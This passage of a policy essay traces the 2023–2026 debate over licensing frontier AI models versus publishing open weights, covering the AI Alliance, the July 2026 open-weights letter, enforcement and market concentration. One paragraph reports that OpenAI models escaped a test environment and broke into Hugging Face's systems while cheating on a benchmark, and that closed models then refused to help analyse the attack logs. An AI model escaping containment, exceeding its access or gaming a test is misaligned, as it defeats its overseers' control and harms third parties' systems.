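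In June 2025 the Alliance, by then more than 180 organisations, split into a research and education charity and a trade association that could campaign on policy. It announced that Anthony Annunziata of IBM and a representative of Meta would co-chair both (AI Alliance, 2025). That November the association wrote to New York's legislative leaders to oppose the RAISE Act, a state bill on the safety of frontier models. It warned that the bill would effectively block the release of frontier open-source models in the state (AI Alliance *Blog*, 2026).

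The founders have since become less visible. In August 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* still listed Annunziata as chairman of the charity but listed nobody from Meta. LeCun was on the board as chief science adviser, but he had left Meta to co-found a startup, AMI Labs. By November the Alliance no longer listed anyone from IBM on its boards either. IBM may not have left, though, because the Alliance's *Blogs* still featured its work that month.

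Membership has kept growing, reaching 205 organisations in 29 countries, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*. The Alliance now focuses mostly on Project Tapestry, which it launched in April 2026 to train models jointly across institutions and countries. Each participant trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the updated weights, which the project merges into a common version. LeCun explained the project's purpose in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, saying that open-weight models were everywhere, but most of the world only downloads the result and "almost no one shapes the process."

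That is a considerable concession from one of the best-known signatories of 2023, because it means publishing weights alone does not give other people a say in how companies build AI. Tapestry would also address the campaign's dependence on Meta, if many institutions could together pay for what Meta might stop giving away.

In a first trial, which finished on 1 September 2026, sites in India, Australia and the United States trained models together without moving their data. The sites had to merge their weights often, since halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, finished early and picked up only a couple of its partner's updates. The Alliance plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It will not attempt a model as large as those of the leading laboratories before the summer of 2027,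 and then only if it can find the money and computing power.

### The letter of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 20 July Axios reported that the Trump administration was again considering how to limit American use of Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the options, which included procurement restrictions and official cybersecurity warnings. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have effectively blocked Americans from using their technology without a government licence.

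Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). He alleged that Chinese developers had stolen intellectual property and said officials had found watermarks from American language models in Chinese systems. Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that American firms should be free to use Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

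These measures differed from the 2023 licensing proposals. Altman and Microsoft had wanted to license developers based on how capable their models were, regardless of country. The Entity List would have restricted users based on the developer's nationality. A company could consistently support one and oppose the other.

On 24 July, 25 organisations published a three-page letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft had shepherded it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that OpenAI signed within about a day. Willison counted 235 signatories on 2 August. A day later the total exceeded 270, including Google and Amazon, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic did not sign and published its own position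 instead.

| Organisation | First 82 names on Mozilla's statement, October 2023 | AI Alliance launch list, December 2023 | Open-weights letter, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Founder | Original signatory |
| Hugging Face, Linux Foundation | Yes | Yes | Original signatories |
| Mozilla | Organiser | No | Original signatory |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Original signatory |
| EleutherAI | Yes | No | Signed by 3 August |
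| IBM | No | Founder | Original signatory |
| Nvidia, Microsoft | No | No | Original signatories |
| OpenAI | No | No | Signed within about a day |
| Google, Amazon | No | No | Signed by 3 August |
| Anthropic | No | No | No |
| AI Now, Electronic Frontier Foundation, Access Now | Yes | No | No |

Microsoft had changed its position the most, from wanting to confine the most capable models to licensed data centres to hosting a letter in favour of open weights. Nvidia's interest was simpler, because open models could speed up the adoption of AI and so increase chip sales, as Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips for the models they host, but a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers generally has to buy chips, often from Nvidia.

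Tom's Hardware observed that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. This was true only on a strict definition of "frontier", because Meta was then charging for Muse Spark and had not yet released its weights, and it stopped being true when OpenAI signed. Signing was less of a reversal for OpenAI than it might appear, because the company already offered some open models alongside its closed ones and the letter did not call for anyone to publish their best work.

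The critics of Big Tech who had signed Mozilla's letter were missing from the 2026 letter. The 2026 letter listed organisations, so individual academics and ministers could not have signed it as they had signed Mozilla's. That does not explain the absence of AI Now, Access Now or the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which could have signed as organisations, though perhaps nobody asked them. By 3 August the list consisted overwhelmingly of companies and investors, so it was much weaker evidence of disinterested support than Mozilla's had been, even though the companies on it were far richer.

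The argument had also changed. Mozilla's signatories named no country and called openness a global priority, while the signatories of 2026 wrote of American leadership, American sovereignty and how "America wins the AI era." The 2026 signatories never used the word "accountability" and made no request like Mozilla's to help regulators monitor large AI systems. They asked the government for more computing power for startups and researchers, for shared data and testing tools, and for restraint over "premature restrictions on open models." They also defended distillation, which Bessent's accusations had made sensitive.

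The letter still discussed safety, but as a secondary concern. The signatories admitted that a developer loses control of weights on release and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. These problems had been the main argument for licensing in 2023. The signatories argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms," whereas supporters of licensing had argued that some harms are too severe to wait for.

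The campaign's argument probably changed more because its audience had changed than because of any new discovery about open models. In the autumn of 2023 the Biden administration and the British government were worried about safety, so the campaign argued that openness was safe. In 2026 the Trump administration was worried about China, so the campaign argued that openness would help America win, without mentioning China. But the signatories included the French company Mistral and the German company Black Forest Labs, and SAP, Siemens, Nokia and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo signed later.

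Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List. Zhou describes a narrower response of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. The letter may have helped, but officials were already considering measures short of a ban before it appeared. They also had reason to hesitate because a ban on weights that anyone can download would be nearly impossible to enforce, a problem Uko (2026) had raised four days before the letter in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

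## The argument that licensing could not be enforced

Enforcement had been part of the case against licensing since June 2023. Opponents claimed that governments could not reliably stop people from training powerful models in the first place. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists whom Mozilla quoted, set out the case in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. (AI as Normal Technology is the current name of their newsletter.)

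### From licences to surveillance

People who plan to misuse a model will not apply for a licence to build it, so a government has to find unlicensed training runs. The usual proposal, as in Microsoft's blueprint, was to have data centres report heavy users of computing power.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection was that training keeps getting cheaper. As chips and algorithms improve, the same capability takes less computing, so a regulator has to detect smaller and smaller training runs. They thought this would take "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and unprecedented international cooperation. Eventually too many people could afford the training for anyone to police them. The know-how was already widespread, since several groups had published their full code and methods. They therefore expected licensing to gain "a few years of time" at most.

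They granted that licensing only models above a high compute threshold, as OpenAI wanted, might be more feasible. But they thought governments would still need extraordinary powers unless every capable developer complied voluntarily.

Their evidence on cost came from image recognition, where the cost of training a program to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a little over 40% a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 million after just over four years and $1 million after eight and a half. So "a few years" is about right for a group with $10 million to spend, but too short for a group with $1 million.

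The compute needed to train a language model to a given level of capability has probably fallen faster than that. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, used about a fifth as much training compute as GPT-4. It came out a little over two years after GPT-4 and scored far higher on Epoch's general index of capability.

Kapoor and Narayanan also cited Falcon, an open-weight Emirati model from 2023 that had outperformed LLaMA. Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, or 552,960 chip-hours. Amazon rented out A100s for between $1.44 and $4.10 an hour, so the training would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at those rates. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated less than $1 million, which requires a price below about $1.81 an hour. That is plausible because bulk buyers usually pay less. The estimate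 leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

But nobody had proposed to license models like Falcon. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used for training. Even if all 384 chips had run at top speed for the full 60 days, they would have performed about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly 1/160 of the 10<sup>26</sup> in the 2023 proposals. Falcon is good evidence that a newcomer could cheaply train a useful model, but the case against licensing frontier models depends on the trend in costs.

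### What a regulator would have to be able to do

Guha and colleagues asked whether disclosure, registration, licensing or auditing would be technically and institutionally feasible. A rule is technically feasible if engineers have agreed methods for doing what it requires, and institutionally feasible if some agency has the people, money and authority to run and enforce it. They also asked whether each rule would reduce the harm it was meant to address, and what other goals it would undermine.

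Licensing did badly on technical feasibility. Crash tests work because engineers know what car accidents look like and can imitate them. A foundation model has no single use, so a regulator doesn't know which failures to test for before granting a licence. Developers also update their models often, so the law would have to specify which updates need a new licence.

The US Food and Drug Administration already deals with a simpler form of this problem, because each AI medical device it reviews does a narrow job. It had approved 950 of these devices by August 2024, and it has begun to let manufacturers get some future changes approved in advance. A more general approval system might be slow, judging by the agency's drug reviews. The median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than nine months after GPT-5, according to Epoch AI.

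Some supporters of licensing accept that speed is a problem. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that US courts would probably allow a rule requiring government approval before a model's release. They think the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. But Congress would have to pass a new law to authorise such a system, and Mark and Scher concede that an agency's normal procedures may be too slow for AI.

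The shortage of experts was an obvious difficulty on the institutional test. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) reported that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States were going into government. Guha and colleagues also thought licensing was especially prone to evasion. When Washington restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just below the limit. An AI developer could similarly train several models below a compute threshold and combine their outputs, or adjust a model to fail the tests that would bring it under the rule. Developers abroad could ignore the licensing requirement.

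The milder tools had similar problems. Disclosure rules may demand information that nobody can collect, and an agency needs expertise to check what it receives. Registration could overwhelm regulators, since even a small share of the more than 120,000 models already on Hugging Face would mean a lot of paperwork. Audits need agreed standards. New York City twice postponed enforcement of its law on bias audits for hiring software after receiving many comments and requests for clarification. Auditors who depend on fees from the companies they inspect may also approve almost anything.

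The most striking example is clinical trials, whose sponsors must record their results in a federal database. In one sample, almost 55% of trials broke the reporting rules. Officials could fine sponsors thousands of dollars a day for reporting late, but they had avoided punishing anyone. The rule failed because officials chose not to enforce it, even though they knew who the sponsors were, so the example is weaker evidence against AI licensing than it looks.

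Guha and colleagues still supported some government action on AI. Their policy brief recommends that developers report harmful incidents, that outside auditors check companies' claims under government supervision, and that existing agencies get stronger powers. Regulators would learn more about AI without having to decide in advance whether a model is safe. But these measures would not stop anyone from publishing dangerous weights, which licences were proposed to prevent.

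### Scarce chips and the value of delay

The enforcement argument is stronger if many people could train a frontier model in secret. To reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in three months, a developer would need more than 41,000 A100s running continuously at top speed, about four times as many chips as Microsoft's supercomputer in Iowa had. A developer using newer chips would need fewer, but would still need a large building to house scarce hardware, a great deal of electricity and suppliers willing to sell to it. A regulator could start with the few companies that make such chips and the few that buy them in bulk, without inspecting everyone's computer.

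Enforcement would get harder over time. At the rate Kapoor and Narayanan cited, a regulator who wanted to catch the same capability after five years would have to look for training runs about 15 times smaller. Supporters of licensing could avoid this problem by covering only the newest models, which would delay the spread of each new capability rather than prevent it.

A delay of a few years could be worth a lot, though Kapoor and Narayanan treated it as a poor return. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute described the gap between closed and open models as preparation time in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something equally good. The institute had recently recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen,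 from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

When the makers of a browser fix a security flaw, the fix can become public before users receive the update. In an experiment reported in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Browser makers can respond by shipping updates faster, but they need time to do this before attackers have the model.

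Competitors need some time to catch up with a new model even if no law slows them down, so only the additional delay can be credited to licensing.

### Can a rule be both unenforceable and stifling?

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, and the campaign often made this argument alongside the claim that licensing could not be enforced. The two are hard to reconcile, because licensing would shut small companies out only if the government could enforce it against them.

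The critics can reply that licensing would deter some developers and not others. A startup or university has an address, lawyers and funders, so it would either comply or give up, while a criminal group or foreign laboratory might carry on. Similarly, when American authorities tightened opioid prescribing, doctors prescribed less and some patients turned to street drugs. A rule can therefore burden honest developers without stopping the dangerous ones. It can also shut out small companies while training is expensive, then fail to contain anything once training is cheap.

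So the two complaints are consistent, but the reply has a weakness. Criminals in 2023 did not have the $100 million and tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. Their realistic option was to download one that a law-abiding company had trained, as people did when LLaMA leaked. Licensing would still have cut off much of that supply even if only law-abiding companies had complied.

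The reply works only if someone outside the law's reach has the money and chips to train a comparable model and is willing to publish it. The dispute is therefore mostly about foreign developers.

### How far behind the open models are

By 2025 several such developers, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, were publishing many of the best open-weight models. Researchers usually measure how far these models trail the frontier by counting the months between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model to reach a similar score. Besides Epoch and UK AISI, the main source of estimates is CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

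| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability, average | 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general capability | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| June 2026 release | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
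| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Models may have seen the public questions during training, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Companies' own descriptions of their models are even less reliable. Despite Moonshot's claims for Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) finds it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models.

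A steady trend is hard to find in these figures. In UK AISI's hacking tests, the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had narrowed by July 2026. Epoch's October figure was close to the upper end of the new range, though Epoch used a different measure. Every estimate puts the lag at under a year, much shorter than the few years that Kapoor and Narayanan thought a licence might gain.

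That doesn't settle whether they were right, because no government licensed frontier models during those years. Chinese companies could learn from American open releases, and they could distil models that American companies sold access to. An American licensing regime might have restricted both and so lengthened the gap, but it could not have forced DeepSeek or Z.ai to apply for a licence.

Even a worldwide licence requirement at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would probably not have covered these companies' models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, roughly 17 to 24 times less than the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lower limits for open releases, but only the lowest, a hundredth of the threshold, would have covered the three models.

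The Chinese companies are also relevant to the argument about scarce chips. The German broadcaster DW reported in August 2026 that they were only a few months behind the frontier, although the United States had restricted their access to the most advanced chips. They had concentrated on open models built with "good enough" technology. The restrictions may explain why the companies were behind at all, but clearly did not keep them years behind.

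### Who can still train a frontier model

Kapoor and Narayanan expected that so many people would eventually be able to train any given model that governments could not police them. That has not happened at the frontier. In August 2026 the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* identified OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. It listed Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as other American developers of frontier models, along with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. CAISI noted in November 2025 that the number of Chinese contenders was growing, but these are still large companies that any government could find.

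In 2026, the US government showed how much control it had over American AI developers. Its June executive order created a voluntary framework that let developers give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them.

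On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to make the model generally available. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress considers this a de facto licensing system.

These episodes are hard to reconcile with a general claim that licensing cannot be enforced. Officials held back two companies' best models within a month. They did so without searching any data centres for secret training runs, because they already knew who had built the models. However, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted in October that the administration had still not published the framework's terms and that nobody outside could be sure which models it covered.

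According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the framework reportedly covered only certain closed models, so open-weight models were apparently exempt. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, the same month that Anthropic had to withdraw its models. The restrictions therefore fell on a company that obeyed American law while a Chinese competitor published its weights freely, as critics of licensing had predicted.

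But GLM-5.2 was not a substitute for Mythos. At hacking, it matched closed models from the previous November to February, before the jump in ability that had alarmed officials. People who wanted to misuse the newest capabilities could not get them from Z.ai that summer. Withholding a model therefore delayed access to its capabilities, probably by months, but a licence that bound only American companies could not stop Chinese developers from catching up in that time.

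## The argument that licensing would entrench the largest companies

Opponents thought licensing would be harmful even if a government could make everyone obey it, including Chinese laboratories, because a few companies would end up controlling the technology. They often made three claims without distinguishing them. The first was that small firms are least able to afford the cost of complying with a licence. The second was that large firms help to shape the rules that govern them and can turn those rules to their own advantage. The third was that people who hold a model's weights gain power over people who can only use it through a company's service.

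### What a licence costs a small developer

Much of the cost of licensing is fixed. Lawyers, outside testers and a written risk assessment might cost about the same for a model that took $1 million to train as for one that took $100 million. A $1 million bill would add 1% to the cost of the larger project and double the cost of the smaller one. Waiting for permission also hurts small firms more, because a startup with a single model has to pay salaries while earning nothing, whereas Google still has its advertising business.

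Supporters of licensing replied that a threshold near 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would exempt small developers, and Anderljung and colleagues also suggested subsidies for smaller organisations. This addresses most of the complaint, at least for firms that train their own small models.

It works less well for firms that build on other people's weights. They may never come near the threshold themselves, but they can't fine-tune a model that nobody was allowed to publish. According to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in July 2026 that two American startups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had each trained Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, further on their own data. The main threshold would not have covered Kimi K2.5, but the lowest limit suggested for open releases would have.

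### Howard and the "Age of Dislightenment"

Jeremy Howard made the fullest argument about unequal access in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), published on 10 July 2023. Howard co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches people to build neural networks. He was responding mainly to "Frontier AI Regulation". Two people involved in that paper had given him a draft to criticise, and one of its authors, Yo Shavit, helped him strengthen the criticism.

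Howard is worried about the case that licensing was meant for, in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If AI's capabilities level off instead, he writes, licensing would be unnecessary and might give some companies a market they hadn't earned, which would be a shame but tolerable.

He argues that a foundation model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. The only way to prevent misuse is to deny people the model itself and give them a narrow service such as ChatGPT. But someone with the full model can do much more than a customer of the service. They can fine-tune it freely, study and change its weights, and use it to build a better model, so their lead grows.

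Howard argues that licensing would give everyone who wants money or power a strong reason to get hold of a full model. Some would spend $100 million or so to train one, and others would use bribery, blackmail or theft. He expects a society of "haves", including large companies, governments and organised crime, and "have-nots" who see AI only through approved services. He argues that such differences in power have historically led to violence and the subjection of whole societies. The board that issued the licences might become the most powerful group in the world. Licensing could therefore undo the gains of the Enlightenment, when societies began to extend education and the vote beyond an elite.

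Howard would regulate the use of models but not their development. He writes that a model only turns numbers into other numbers, so it can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. He thinks the law should punish people who misuse models, and normally not the people who make them. He also wants governments to secure sensitive equipment. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he argues, protecting every such printer would be a big job, but a much smaller one than restricting the world's computers. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and in some cases the laboratory or hospital would have to pass safety checks and audits in advance.

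He is right that a service gives its customers less power than the weights would, but licensing would not have created that difference. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already keeping their best weights private in 2023, though no law required it. Licensing would have stopped others from publishing an equally good model, but that matters only if someone was going to publish one. Publishing weights also leaves a good deal of inequality in place, because a company with 100,000 chips can do far more with the same weights than a person with a laptop.

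Howard's case for safety depends on defenders outnumbering attackers. Most people are not "Bad Guys", he writes, and with the full power of AI they could find and counter threats together. That is plausible for software, where one person's fix can protect everyone, but much less plausible for biology, if a few people could start a pandemic that takes years to control. One co-author of "Frontier AI Regulation" later recalled a seminar at which the group asked Howard whether he would still release a system that turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like the vote. Howard answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb. He may be right, but his essay assumes extremely powerful AI, so it needed to address the possibility that he is wrong.

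Howard also wrote that the paper had failed to address what he considered the main question, the power of those with full access, though he added that he had not seen anyone else address it either. The published version does discuss concentrated power, but only briefly, near the end of a long paper. It warns that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, and recommends powers to prevent abuses of market dominance and government support for wide access to low-risk systems. The co-author pointed out that several of the paper's authors had written about concentrated power before, but agreed that the paper should have discussed it more.

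An incident in July 2026 gives some support to his worry about restricted services. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. Without those, it would have had to persuade other companies to make an exception.

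### Five harms of concentration

Kapoor and Narayanan worried about more ordinary effects. In the AI as Normal Technology article where they made their argument about enforcement, they named five harms that could get worse if only a handful of companies could build the best models.

Two of these risks come from monoculture, where many applications depend on the same model. In 2023, thousands of apps ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. An attacker who found a prompt that made the model reveal private data could try it on all of them.

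Monoculture also links decisions that would otherwise be independent. Suppose that software for screening résumés wrongly rejects one good candidate in five. If a good candidate applies to five employers whose tools make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all five reject her is about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same tool and it treats her the same way each time, the chance is one in five. The error rate is the same in both cases, but with a shared tool the mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people.

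Two more harms concern speech and opinion. A few developers would decide what chatbots may discuss, and the views their chatbots express could sway millions of users. The fifth harm Kapoor and Narayanan list is regulatory capture. They thought the lobbying for licences was already an example, and that if it succeeded, AI companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

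The example of GPT-3.5 also shows that monoculture can arise without licensing, since developers had chosen the model freely. Open weights don't necessarily prevent it either. If thousands of startups fine-tune the same Llama model, they may all inherit the same flaw, although each can try to fix its own copy. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted a varied group of academics, companies and non-profits to develop and evaluate state-of-the-art models. Licensing could have made that harder, but so could the cost of training.

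### The accusations of October 2023

In September 2023 the venture capitalist Bill Gurley said that leading AI companies were spreading a negative message about open source because it was their biggest threat, Fortune (2023) reported. In October Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and had taught Altman at Stanford, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open source, according to Business Insider. He said such fears could lead to licensing, which risked crushing innovation, though he accepted that some regulation might be necessary.

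LeCun had already warned of regulatory capture "under the guise of AI safety", in the words of The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. On the weekend before the Bletchley summit, he wrote in a post quoted by Futurism that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were the ones "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He predicted that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

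Hassabis denied LeCun's accusation two days later, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He said he was worried about present harms such as deepfakes, about misuse, and about losing control of very capable systems, and that governments should not wait until the eve of disaster to act. This would not have reassured LeCun, who feared restrictions on access, because Hassabis also said that misuse raised questions about the spread of AI systems and access to them.

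In June, Altman called the accusation "transparently, intellectually dishonest" and said that nobody should trust one company, or one person, with the technology, Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* reported. In November, the day before OpenAI's board dismissed him, he said he didn't want regulators to go after startups or open-source models, or to favor companies like his through regulatory capture, according to Fortune (2023).

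Ng and LeCun accused executives of exaggerating their fears and argued that the resulting rules would favour the executives' companies. They had little evidence of exaggeration. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed a public statement in May comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but they could have done so out of either conviction or calculation. Ng's account also fits Microsoft poorly. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, largely dismissed the extinction risk in a June interview, a few weeks after the company had endorsed licensing. Microsoft may have wanted licences for commercial reasons, but Nadella was not frightening people to get them.

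Licensing could entrench the largest companies even if everyone involved was sincere. That Altman would profit from a rule is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it does not make them wrong. The same goes for LeCun, whose employer was giving models away for its own commercial reasons. Meta and IBM were established companies too, and by December large companies on both sides were lobbying hard for rules that suited them, as The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) reported. Companies can also capture a regulator by persuading it to do too little, so a successful campaign by Meta against licensing would also have shaped the rules in a large company's interest.

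### Competition without licences

Governments did not adopt the licensing schemes proposed in 2023, but the frontier AI market is still concentrated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead it, and the expense of training has kept most others out.

Competition is strong just below the frontier, and much of it comes from open weights. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are still Chinese, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for developers who want a model to download and modify. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley because it came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. If open models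 win, according to Axios, AI will become more like a commodity, which could reduce the profit margins of OpenAI and Anthropic.

This is good evidence for part of the campaign's argument. Customers who can switch to a cheap open model have some protection against high prices, and a rule that kept such models off the market would remove that protection. But the competitors are mostly not the American startups and volunteers the campaign spoke for in 2023. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is one of China's largest companies. Protecting American companies from it would have required restrictions on using foreign models as well as domestic licensing.

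It has also left people dependent on a different small group of companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

### The dispute of July 2026

The accusation of regulatory capture came up again when the Trump administration considered restricting those Chinese models. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and closed-model companies stood to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Critics including Sacks said this could amount to regulatory capture. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework for evaluating models. OpenAI had not explained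 how open models would fit into that framework.

OpenAI then signed the open-weights letter and Anthropic did not, so Anthropic took most of the criticism. Sacks said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". On 27 July Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but would not stop criminals or the Chinese army from using those models.

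Amodei asked for three other things: tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access to AI helps defenders, raising an objection that Howard's essay had left open. In biology, he argued, a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years.

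Masnick (2026) was unconvinced in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, adding in the headline that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." The criticism has some merit, since chip controls and limits on distillation would both slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But Amodei argued against banning American businesses from using Chinese models, which would have helped Anthropic more directly because those businesses are its potential customers. That is some evidence of sincerity, though he risked little by opposing an unpopular ban.

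OpenAI's behaviour fits the simple version of the capture theory even less well. Its president, Greg Brockman, had given $26 million to a pro-Trump political fund in January, so the company had a friendly audience in Washington. Yet when journalists asked him in July about a ban on Chinese models, he made it clear, without saying so directly, that he did not support one, according to Fortune (2026). In June, Altman had urged Congress to fund more AI testing but not to require government approval before a release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. He had asked for such a requirement in 2023, when OpenAI's lead was larger. If OpenAI mainly wanted licensing to keep competitors out, it dropped the idea just as the competition became serious.

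The two companies also disagreed about a Massachusetts bill on frontier AI. Anthropic backed a version that required independent tests every six months for catastrophic risks and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Either company could be serving its own interests, Anthropic by raising costs for competitors and OpenAI by keeping its own costs down.

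Hassabis's plan that month comes closer to what LeCun had described. He proposed a standards body for AI modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Before publishing the plan, he spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival laboratories, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Regulators need advice from people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for a few companies. But smaller developers would be joining a system whose outline the largest had already discussed among themselves.

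By September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for regulation and for independent tests before release. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what they stood to gain, and pointed to the midterm elections and the companies' planned stock market listings. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, noted that the warnings came just as cheaper Chinese models were reducing the American companies' commercial advantage. The timing is suspicious, but better open models could also explain it, since they increase both the competition and the danger the companies were warning about.

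The details of a testing rule would matter more than its sponsors' motives. Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, and would apply to both Anthropic and Moonshot. But if a model failed the tests, Anthropic might still offer it as a monitored service, while Moonshot could not publish the weights.

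## Whether corporate openness spread power or concentrated it

Opponents of licensing argued that open release was the way to stop a few companies from controlling AI. Some longstanding critics of those companies disagreed, though they didn't favour licensing either. They thought Meta and others were calling products "open" while keeping control of them, and that even thorough openness would leave the most expensive parts of AI with the same owners. Their main example was Llama 2.

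### What Meta allowed people to do with Llama 2

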